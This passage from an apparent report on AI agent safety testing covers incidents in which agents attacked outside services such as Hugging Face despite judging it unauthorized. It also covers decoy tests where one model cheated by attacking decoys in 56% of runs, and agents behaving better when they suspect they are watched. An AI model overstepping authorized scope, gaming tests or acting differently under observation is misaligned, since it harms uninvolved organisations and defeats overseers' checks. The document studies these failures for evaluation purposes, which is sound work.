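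False beliefs can't excuse all the behaviour in the other two cases. At OpenAI, one agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" because it was an unrelated external service, but still put the goal first. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their tasks. A few others refused to join, saying the attack was unethical. The evidence from AISI's incident is mixed, and AISI can't say when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

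The main evidence for what the agents believed is their written reasoning, which may not be accurate. For Mythos 5, AISI had only a summary written by a smaller model, which at one point apparently refused to continue because the plans involved deception. The Record notes that Anthropic's research has often found such reasoning inaccurate, while METR's work suggests that it can still be very informative.

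If agents act on what they believe about their surroundings, a range test could overstate or understate the danger they pose. An agent that thinks nothing around it is real may do things on a range that it would never do to a hospital. An agent that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better than it would in use. Realistic ranges also create a risk in live use, because the more closely they resemble real networks, the more easily an agent can mistake a real network for a range.

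Testers could measure part of this effect on a sealed range by giving the same agent the same task many times and changing only what the prompt says about the network, for instance that it is simulated, that it belongs to a working hospital, or nothing at all. If the number of forbidden actions changed a lot, they would know not to rely on the agent's conduct in ordinary tests. If it didn't change, the agent might not have believed the prompt, so testers would also have to read its reasoning.

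### Testing whether an agent stays in scope

A range usually scores whether the attacker reached the goal, so an agent that breaks into an outside company on the way loses no points. Yu and colleagues counted attacks on forbidden machines separately in their trial, and the number was high. OpenAI has now built a test for such behaviour. It placed decoy targets in the simulated security infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so an agent could work on its task or try to cheat by attacking a decoy.

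GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards. Astra never went for them and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a second test, on office work, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just refused one of its actions.

The decoy test probably compares the two models fairly, since both were given the same decoys. But the 56% does not predict the rate in other settings. The same model took unsanctioned action in only one of its 35 runs at AISI, or about 3%, with live internet access and its cyber filters off. OpenAI chose tasks that were very hard or impossible and put the decoys within reach, which makes cheating much more likely than on a typical task.

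Astra's perfect result is harder to interpret because OpenAI didn't say how many tests it ran, and a perfect score on a few tests proves little. OpenAI also designed the decoys after the Hugging Face incident, while it was training its models not to repeat that behaviour. Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or to avoid situations that resemble that incident. Decoys built by an outside tester, in a setting unlike ExploitGym, would help show which.

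Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the rarest failures. If an agent leaves its permitted area in 1 of 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Irregular typically has two or three days to test a model before release. Testers can use decoys to provoke the same failure in far fewer runs, but they then learn only how the agent behaves when it encounters a decoy, not how often it will encounter similar opportunities on a live network.
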